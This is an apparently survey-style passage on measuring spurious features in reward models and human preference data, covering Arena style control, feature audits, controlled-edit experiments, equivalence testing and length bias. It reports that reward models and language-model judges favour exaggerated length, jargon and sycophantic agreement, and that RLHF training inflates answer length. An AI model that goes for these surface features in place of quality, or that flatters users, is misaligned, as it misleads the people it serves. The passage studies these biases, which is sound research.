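Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations. Their main reward models have only 1 billion parameters (a smaller check with 3 billion agreed), and the features explain about half of the variation in performance on unseen PRISM pairs. In Community Alignment, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics and suspect that the recruitment explains the gap, but education and recruitment overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate with these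 data.

### Correcting for style with a regression

Stratifying on several features quickly leaves too little data in each group. Five features with four levels each make 1,024 groups, many of which would be empty. A regression avoids this problem by assuming that each feature has a simple effect that is the same regardless of the other features.

The best-known use is style control on Chatbot Arena. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that ranks the models:

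$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big).$$

The numbers $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ holds the weight on each difference. The list covers length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, with $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ as the token counts, the difference is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

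Dividing by the total makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 a negligible one (0.02).

Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, another 2024 method that Li and colleagues cite, applies the same idea to a benchmark judged by a language model. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

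The corrected score compares models at equal style, which amounts to comparing their substance only if style and substance do not affect each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an answer that works through its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. They call the analysis observational and hoped to follow it with randomised trials.

The assumption that a feature has the same effect everywhere is also doubtful. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji counts and tone to the regression, using a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had typed prompts like "Roast me". A single weight for a very negative tone averages its effect across users who wanted insults and those who did not.

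Style effects also differ between kinds of task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the web search ranking would return to a default without the style correction while the team studied how style works there. This implies that other rankings had the correction by default. The correction still seems to be in use, since Arena staff later refreshed a style-controlled text ranking in their public data after a user, andreferretti, complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' preferences since July 2026. These reward models could reintroduce style effects unless their developers also correct for style.

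### When the correction removes quality

All these corrections risk *overcontrol*, which means holding fixed something through which quality affects the reward. Suppose two models answer household repair questions equally well, except that model D sometimes includes extra useful steps. Each extra step adds 20 words to the answer and 0.5 to the reward.

| Extra useful steps from D | Extra words from D | D wins |
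|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 73% |
| 4 | 80 | 88% |

With the same number of pairs in each row, D wins 70% of the time. If we add the difference in word count to the regression, a weight of 0.025 per word fits the table perfectly, and the two models come out with identical strengths. The correction removes all of D's advantage, which came from useful steps.

Suppose instead that the extra words were padding and that voters mistook length for effort. The table would be the same, and a tie would be the right verdict. Adding the number of useful steps to the regression would not help in the original case, because steps and words always rise together and the regression cannot separate their effects.

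For each prediction task, Spangher and colleagues listed the features they considered spurious, then subtracted the part of the full model's score that those features could predict. For jokes, removing 58 features lowered the AUC from 0.747 to 0.641. For predicting which press releases journalists picked up, removing 23 features lowered it from 0.774 to 0.729. They treat the lower figures as minimums because a longer story can also be a better one, and the subtraction removes the effect of quality along with that of length.

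They also ran a placebo test, which more analysts should do. They randomly reassigned each text's list of spurious feature values to another text and repeated the subtraction. The AUC fell by only 0.004 for jokes, but by 0.034 for press releases. The latter was about three quarters of the original drop, so most of the apparent removal of bias from press releases was estimation noise.

The subtraction can also remove too little, because it captures only linear relationships. In seven of 13 tasks, a more flexible model could still recover small traces of the removed features, accounting for 2 to 11% of the remaining variation in the score.

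### An audit that combines the tests

Spangher and colleagues had to decide which features were spurious before subtracting anything. They define a feature as spurious if its association with the label comes from something other than the quality of the work, such as how the researchers collected the texts. They hold that statistics alone cannot identify these features, because no calculation on texts, features and labels can show where an association comes from. Their audit, which has 14 components in five stages, therefore gathers evidence about one suspected source at a time and leaves the decision about what is spurious to judgement at the end.

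| Stage | What the researchers do to each criterion |
|---|---|
| Basic checks | Drop it if nearly every text gets the same score. Check that known good texts outscore known bad ones, and that these outscore scrambled ones. |
| Channel tests | Score texts with the words shuffled. Measure how much of the score length and formatting explain. Score paraphrases. Compare the score with a classifier that sees only short strings of characters. |
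| Path tests | Look for the association within strata and within matched pairs. Shuffle labels within and across groups. Fit on one period or source and test on another. Compare two recordings of the same item. |
| Changes to the collection | Process winners and losers from the same source in the same way. Delete boilerplate such as signatures and web links. |
| Judgement | A language model decides whether the criterion concerns the quality of the work or how the item was collected, selected or presented. A second model settles disagreements. |

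The paper lists six components as running on every task, including the shuffled words, the character classifier, the matched pairs and the final judgement. The changes to the collection ran only where the data allowed, and three of the path tests are planned for later.

The fourth stage can matter more than modelling. In an early version of the *Wigleaf* data, the Top 50 stories came from live web pages and the others from an archive. The source alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.90. After the researchers fetched every story from the archive, the word-frequency classifier's AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.541.

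To test the audit, they planted an artifact by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone therefore predicts popularity with an AUC of 0.70. They wrote one criterion that described the mark plainly and another that made it sound like a virtue, "typographic closure after the punchline". They then ran the tests on both, along with two genuine criteria.

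| Criterion | AUC on shuffled text | Share explained by surface features | Correlation with character classifier | AUC overall, then within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote mark, described plainly | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.71, then 0.50 |
| Footnote mark, disguised | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.70, then 0.50 |
| The joke has a clear reveal | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59, then 0.59 |
| The point is quotable | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.62, then 0.63 |

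Three of the four tests flagged both planted criteria and neither of the genuine ones. The fourth, shuffling, failed to detect the mark because it moved the mark away from the end of the joke. These results somewhat overstate how well the tests work, because two of the three successful tests depended on the researchers already knowing about the mark. They had included it among the surface features and used it to form the strata. Only the character classifier could have found the mark without that knowledge.

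Inspecting a classifier's most predictive strings can miss rare artifacts. In a set of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, 85 contained a notice that a bot had merged the change, but the site had recorded most of these as rejections. The notice was too rare to appear among the classifier's most predictive strings. A direct check on boilerplate caught it because only 19% of the changes with the notice counted as merged, compared with 86% of the rest.

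Of the 180 criteria already on record for the jokes, 112 counted as quality and 68 as nuisance. The statistical tests flagged none of the quality criteria, but they also missed 62 of the 68 nuisance criteria (91%). The language model judged those 62 to be spurious.

Part of the reason is that the thresholds are strict. A criterion gets a flag only if, for example, surface features explain more than half of its variation, or its AUC drops by more than 0.08 within strata. The larger reason is that most nuisance features statistically resemble real qualities. They predict the label to some extent and are not just proxies for length. A comparison within strata can expose them only if someone has thought of the confounder and measured it.

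Nearly everything therefore depends on the language model's judgement, and the evidence that this judgement is accurate is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The model correctly sorted all nine test criteria and, in earlier rounds, all 156 pairs of planted probes, but the researchers had built those cases to have known answers. For the 68 nuisance criteria, the "true" labels seem to come from the same kind of judgement, since the procedure uses it to assign the final label. If so, the model's agreement with them shows little more than consistency.

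Some of the features listed as spurious are easy to accept, such as an answer's position on the page in a mathematics forum. Others are more debatable. The list for academic papers includes grammatical slips and a link to public code in the abstract, but a reviewer might reasonably penalise the slips and give credit for the code. The list for jokes includes puns that readers already know, but many people would say a joke is worse if they have heard it before.

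## Controlled edits judged by people

The most direct way to test for an artifact is to change one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone, and see whether people's preferences change. For example, old votes can't show whether a joke would have done better with a fresher pun, but people can be asked to judge a version with the pun rewritten. The two versions share a topic, an author and most of their words, so the usual confounders can't explain a difference in how people judge them.

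Take the short explanations of technical terms in brackets, which the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy listed among one reward model's biases. To find out whether they improve an answer, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a standard of quality and judges who can apply it. Ordinary readers can say which version they prefer, but only someone who knows the subject can say whether the explanations are right.
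2. Collect prompts of the kind in question, with one answer to each.
3. Make a second version of each answer that differs only in the explanations.
4. Read the pairs, before anyone votes, and throw out those in which something else changed.
5. Show the versions in random order to people who don't know the purpose of the test, and let them call a tie.
6. Calculate the effect and its margin of error.

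The effect is the change in the share of people who prefer the answer once it has the edit. If $A$ is the original, $A'$ the edited version and $B$ a rival answer to the same prompt, then

$$\text{effect} = P(A' \succ B) - P(A \succ B).$$

If 52% of one group prefer A to B, and 58% of a second group prefer A', the edited version of A, to B, the effect of the edit is 6 percentage points. Estimating the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency requires this kind of evidence, which ordinary datasets lack.

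Another design drops the rival answer and shows both versions to the same person. If the versions are equally good, the votes should split evenly, so the effect is $P(A' \succ A) - 0.5$. This design needs about a quarter as many judgements to detect an effect of a given size. However, a reader who sees two nearly identical answers will look for the difference, and may form an opinion about brackets that they would not otherwise have had.

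### Five features, judged by people and by models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the cheaper design to compare people with reward models on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call a response vague if it touches on many points without saying much about any of them.

The study used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions were generated to include an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The judges compared the two rewrites.

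Three people judged each pair and explained their choices, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were crowdworkers, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs, scored the same answers. Three general language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the better answer in each pair.

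In the paper's main results, models favoured the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The paper calls the second figure "miscalibration", a word that more often refers to probabilities that don't match how often things happen. Both figures are averages of very different results.

The models and the people mostly agreed on structure. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the reward models differed from the majority on 12.6% of pairs. If quality means what raters choose, structure was a sign of quality for these questions.

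People chose the version with exaggerated jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. That is close to an even split, so the reward models showed little preference either way, whereas people disliked jargon. Preferences on length were more clearly opposite, with people choosing the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%.

The sycophancy results show why the two measures need to be read together. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices, even though they chose the more agreeable version only slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The general language models were further from the human rate, choosing that version roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

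Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score the judges' agreement on a pair as 1 if all three made the same choice and 2/3 if one dissented. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three judges choosing at random would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. So the majority's choice on any one length or sycophancy pair was close to random, and even an ideal reward model would often have disagreed with it. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges knew what the experiment was about.

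The overall shares are more trustworthy. Each feature had about 90 usable pairs, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 points, and people's aversion to jargon was much larger than that. The shares do exaggerate how lopsided opinion was, because they count majority votes rather than individual votes. If each judge has a 40% chance of choosing the longer answer, a majority of three judges will choose it only 35% of the time.

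### Biases from the data and biases from the base model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and winning in the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for the human labels and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. People slightly favored answers with less of a feature, while the reward models clearly favored answers with more. This difference in direction matters more than the difference in strength, which they summarize by describing the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices.

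This is good evidence about the reward models, because each pair consisted of two versions of one answer, but it is weaker evidence about the preference data. To study the data, the researchers took 2,500 training pairs and picked out those in which only one answer had the feature. The structured answer won 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon won 54.4%.

Answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but lost four times out of five when a rewrite added the jargon. A spurious correlation would produce this pattern, for instance if more expert answers tend to use more technical terms and win for their expertise. But the rewrites may have added a different kind of jargon from the kind in the training data. GPT-4o was told to use "advanced jargon" suited to a technically proficient audience, although the questions came from the general public. One of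 the paper's examples says that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". People who dislike that phrase may still accept a technical term in an answer that needs one.

A reward model can also have biases that don't come from its preference data. Developers build reward models on language models that have already learned from an enormous amount of text, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some preferences come from this earlier training.

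Researchers scored every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

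Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two starting points, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

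These experiments used one-word answers about values, so they don't show that a bias towards jargon or long answers also comes from pretraining. But they do suggest comparing two reward models trained on the same pairs. If only one favours a feature, the pairs alone can't explain the bias, and cleaning them may not remove it.

### Edits that change too much

The main weakness of controlled edits is that they rarely change only the intended feature. In one of the length examples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short version is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". Readers may therefore choose the short version because they dislike the other's wording, or the long one because they want the advice, rather than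 because of length.

Language models also make changes that a quick check would miss. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a claim's certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. If an edit meant to change only politeness also makes the text more confident, judges may respond to the confidence.

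One precaution is to ask people whether the edit made the answer worse. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced words with synonyms so that language models acting as judges would not recognise their own answers. The judges then favoured their own answers less, but this could have been because the synonyms made those answers worse. The paper's study of 500 examples makes that explanation less likely, because people rated the original and altered versions as equivalent in quality.

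A more general remedy comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, and is the reason *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had GPT-4o rewrite its answers twice. Suppose a language model rewrites an answer $y$ to add a feature, and write the result as $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$. The obvious estimate of the feature's effect on a reward $R$ compares the rewrite with the original:

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y).$$

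This includes everything else that the rewriting changed. So they have the model rewrite the new version again to remove the feature, and compare the two rewrites:

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

If the model always corrects spelling, both texts now have correct spelling, and the difference between them no longer includes it.

Reber and colleagues tested single and double rewrites on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites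 correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

The method provably works under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. The typos satisfy both conditions, but jargon may not, because a model that adds technical terms may also make claims more precise, and one that removes them may leave out details.

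The second rewrite can also add its own changes. In the scientific sentences that Belem and colleagues studied, most shifts in certainty happened in the first paraphrase, so comparing two rewrites should cancel much of the shift. In medical sentences the shifts built up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the examples more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A text rewritten twice may therefore sound more confident than one rewritten once.

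Double rewrites put both texts in the rewriting model's prose, so human judgments of them show whether people like jargon in answers that GPT-4o has polished. People might feel differently about jargon in a rougher answer.

### Editing in both directions

Adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. For example, a reader who never missed explanations in brackets might still be annoyed to lose them. Reber and colleagues therefore estimated the two effects separately and found that they can differ substantially.

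*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing answers in both directions. The system compares two answers that the model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference, such as that the higher-scoring one "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A language model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposed reason passes only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

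Many plausible reasons fail the test. Between 35 and 38% of GPT-4o's proposed reasons passed, depending on the reward model. After He and colleagues trained smaller models on the results of such tests, 38 to 48% of those models' proposals passed. About 25% would pass if scores moved up or down at random after each edit, so a pass on a single pair is fairly weak evidence.

The same design would work with human judges, and unlike editing in one direction, it can separate the effect of a feature from the effect of rewriting. Suppose a feature is worth 6 points, and any rewriting makes an answer worse by 4 points because the prose becomes stiffer. Adding the feature then changes the share by 6 − 4 = 2 points, and removing it changes the share by −6 − 4 = −10. Half the difference between the two results is 6, the true effect. A researcher who only removed the feature would put its value at 10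 points, and one who only added it might conclude that it hardly mattered. The calculation assumes that the feature is worth as much when added as when removed, and that rewriting does the same damage both ways.

Editing in both directions doesn't help if the edit also improves the answer in some other way. One of the prompts in *RewardExplainer* was "Why can cattle fly?" The weaker answer said that cattle can't fly, but only after a muddled remark about their having wings. To make it more direct, the rewriting model put a plain "No" and the correct fact at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Some of that gain may have come from directness and some from clearing up the confusion.

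To limit such changes, the system first finds the words in each answer that show the behaviour and tells the rewriting model to make its edits there. Language models rated these edits above 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. Without this guidance, the ratings were almost as high for edits that added the behaviour but fell to around 8 for edits that removed it, perhaps because removing something from a finished answer leaves more to repair.

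### Showing that a feature makes no difference

Calling a feature spurious means claiming that people don't care about it, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that. Suppose 54 of 100 people prefer the version with explanations in brackets. The difference from 50 isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so people in general might mildly dislike the explanations or like them a good deal.

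An *equivalence test* assumes that a feature's effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to rule out effects of that size or larger. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and the feature passes if the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the interval must fit between 45% and 55%. Even a 50–50 split of 100 votes would fail, because its interval runs from 42% to 58%.

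The margin needs a reason and should be set before the study is run. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margins that its data would have passed, but warns that these figures only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. If the narrowest margin turns out to be 20 points, the study was too small.

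When a reader can't choose between two versions of a text, the tie is direct evidence that the versions are equivalent. *TextSeal* (2026) included ties for this reason when it tested whether people could tell ordinary text from text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model that wrote it. Three people judged each sample, and the margin was 5%. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 600 see no difference, 220 prefer the edited answer and 180 prefer the original. The edit's share is 55% if ties are left out, but only 52% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

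For preference data, the right margin also depends on how the labels are used afterwards, because training can amplify an effect as small as 5 points. With the same settings as in the earlier example of disclaimers, a feature that 55% of people prefer would end up in 88% of answers, and one that 51% prefer would end up in about 60%.

### How many judgements it takes

A narrow margin is expensive. If $n$ people each make one judgement and opinion is nearly evenly divided, the standard error of the share is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses the rule that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish 55% from 50%, we therefore need

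$$2.8 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.05, \qquad \sqrt{n} = 28, \qquad n = 784.$$

So it takes about 780 independent judgements. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| True share preferring the edited answer | Judgements for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 200 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52.5% | About 3,100 |
| 51% | About 19,600 |

Showing equivalence takes slightly more judgements. With a 5-point margin, a study needs about 860 judgements for an 80% chance of passing if the feature has no effect, and about 1,700 if it has a harmless effect of 2 points. A 1-point margin, which might be sensible given the training example, would take over 21,000 judgements even for a feature with no effect. Few teams will pay for that, so a claim that a feature is spurious will usually mean that its effect is too small to notice in a study of reasonable size.

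Most studies are much smaller. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, the median human evaluation covered 100 texts. With one judgement per text, such a study could reliably detect only effects of 14 points or more. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 100 judgements, a result must reach about 60% to be significant. If the true rate is 55%, every significant result in the right direction will be at least double the true effect.

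The judgements also have to be independent. Three people who judge the same pair react to the same quirks in it, so their votes carry less information than votes on three separate pairs. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, a study with three votes per pair needs 1.6 times as many judgements, or about 1,250 instead of 784. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add pairs than to collect more votes on each.

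### Separate estimates for each type of prompt

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an equivalence test. If explanations in brackets help beginners as much as they annoy experts, and the judges are an even mix of the two, the average effect could be close enough to zero to pass the test, even though the explanations matter to both groups.

Existing data suggests that such differences are common. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, comparing answers to the same prompt. On average, answers with one standard deviation more refusal and disclaimer language were rated 2.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. On controversial topics, this penalty was 1.2 points smaller, and longer answers gained more than usual. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 data, preferred answers to coding prompts were 19.4% longer than rejected ones,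 but only 3.6% longer in the multilingual part. These are correlations, so the effect of an edit may not differ in the same way, but they show which types of prompt are worth testing separately.

The choice of prompts also affects the cost. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that prompts that bring out differences between answers produce larger preference margins and so need fewer judgements, while open-ended prompts produce smaller margins. A researcher could save money by testing brackets only on questions full of technical terms, but the result would apply only to questions like those.

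Each type of prompt needs its own full sample, so detecting 5-point effects in four types takes about 3,100 judgements. Showing that the effect differs between two types takes larger samples, because both estimates have errors. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between beginners and experts takes about 1,570 judgements from each group. The researcher should also name the types before collecting judgements. Someone who divides the results into 20 types afterwards can expect about one of them to show a significant effect by chance, even if the feature has no effect.

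## Length and formatting

Researchers have argued about length and formatting more than about any other surface features. Much of the disagreement eases if we separate the different reasons an answer is long or formatted a certain way. An answer can be longer because it includes another useful step or because it repeats itself. It can contain a numbered list because the user asked for one or because the model uses them in every answer.

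### How much of the reward gain came from length

Researchers have suspected length since early RLHF experiments, in which answers kept getting longer during training. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward came with the added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack's preferences come from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote better and worse replies as instructed.

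The answers were sorted into bins 20 tokens wide, and the rewards before and after training were compared within each bin. The average gain within bins is the gain at roughly equal length. The rest of the gain came from answers getting longer.

| Dataset | Average length before and after | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
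| Stack | 203 to 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT reward model depended most on length, even though the longer answer won only 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, compared with 63.1% in RLCD. It was also the least accurate of the three. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs and may have relied on a small number of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won.

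They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers over those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On Stack and RLCD, the length formula scored one point higher than the real reward model.

The reward models may have measured more than length. An answer that grows from 100 to 230 tokens may also contain twice as many facts, and in the binned analysis the value of those facts counts as an effect of length. Training on the length formula also did more than lengthen the answers. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The answers from the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time.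 The training penalty for diverging from the starting model may have steered the policy away from repetition and towards fuller descriptions. The judges were also language models and may have had their own length bias.

Models' answers still get longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer, so the higher score didn't require longer answers.

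### Padding and information

The best-known attempt to say what people get from a longer answer is by Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They propose that the quality of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is *desirability*, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness and does not depend on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, estimated with a form of entropy that rises when the text adds new content but not when it repeats itself.

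To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval under different instructions and compare the results with its ordinary answers. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But answers written under instructions to be thorough beat the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore did not simply pick the longer text.

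They also asked for answers in five length ranges and compared each set with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 0.506 |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 0.576 |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 0.605 |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 0.622 |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 0.635 |

The win rate peaks at around 700 words and then falls, although the information measure keeps rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. A fixed penalty per word cannot match this curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also drops the assumption that reward rises linearly with length.

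The table shows one language model's preferences, but Hu and colleagues also ran a human study with 25 professionals and researchers who knew language models well. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, concise answers won 10.8% of the time and detailed ones 61.6%. Hu and colleagues then replaced each ordinary answer with one in the same 200-word range as the answer it was compared with. Concise answers now won 29.6% of the time and detailed ones 56.0%. Matching the lengths roughly halved both the penalty for concise answers and the bonus for detailed ones.

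We can't attribute all of the remaining difference to content, because the length ranges are so wide that a 50-word answer and a 150-word answer both fall in the lowest one. The information measure also doesn't account for what the reader needs. For a prompt about whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges preferred a much shorter one.

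### The right length depends on the question

The tweet needed a short answer, but a request for a business plan does not. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections went wrong by suppressing length equally for every question. Their reward model calculates

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x)\,\ell(x, y),$$

where $q$ is a quality score, $\ell$ is a length score, and $p$ is a weight that depends only on the prompt. Training pushes $q$ to be uncorrelated with the number of tokens and $\ell$ to be closely correlated with it. Length can then count for a lot after one prompt and for almost nothing after another.

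They compared this adaptive method with two earlier corrections on WebGPT. The first discards pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. The second, ODIN, also learns separate scores for quality and length, but then discards the length score.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors when the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
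| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both earlier corrections reduced errors on pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer, but added so many errors on the other pairs that overall accuracy fell by three to four points. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters. If some raters mistook padding for effort, a corrected model that disagreed with them may have been right.

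Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the last column "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by whether the question called for a long answer. Any method that relies less on length will make more errors where the longer answer won, whether or not the question needed one. The rise from 19.5% to 45.1% therefore doesn't show that ODIN failed to account for a real need for length.

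A further test, on four Reddit forums covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, is more convincing. The correlation between people's ratings and length varied among the forums. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other to see how much a reward model's accuracy depended on length. The uncorrected model relied heavily on length in every forum and ODIN relied on it little, while the adaptive model's reliance followed the human pattern more closely. However, the test covered only four forums, and upvotes still only reflect readers' choices.

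The adaptive method's lead over no correction is also fragile. It held on a second dataset, but the uncorrected model was more accurate on Stack and with two other base models. In all these tests, however, the adaptive method beat both corrections that treat every question alike.

Human raters can make the same adjustment if the instructions ask for it. In the rating guide for HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues define verbosity relative to what the prompt asks for, so two answers of the same length can get different verbosity scores. But an answer counts as verbose whether its extra length is repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so a low verbosity score doesn't identify a better answer.

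Users sometimes specify a length, and a 300-word answer to a request for 50 words fails part of the task even if every word is useful. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* finds that language models often struggle to follow length instructions, and proposes training reward models to separate content preferences from length requirements. A correction that makes a reward model ignore length would leave it unable to judge whether a response follows these instructions.

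### Changing the words without changing the content

Ordinary data rarely separates padding from information, but a researcher can write answers that do. Suppose someone asks how to cook dried kidney beans, which contain a natural toxin that gentle simmering may not destroy. The short answer is:

> Soak the beans overnight, drain them, then simmer in fresh water until soft.

A padded version adds ten words and no information:

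> Dried beans need some preparation before you can eat them. Soak the beans overnight, drain them, then simmer in fresh water until soft.

Another version uses the same ten extra words for a step that matters:

> Soak the beans overnight, drain them, boil hard in fresh water for ten minutes to destroy a natural toxin, then simmer until soft.

Comparing the short answer with the padded one measures the effect of extra words, and comparing the padded answer with the one that includes the boiling step measures the effect of that step at equal length. Most datasets compare only the short answer with the one that includes the step, which mixes the two effects.

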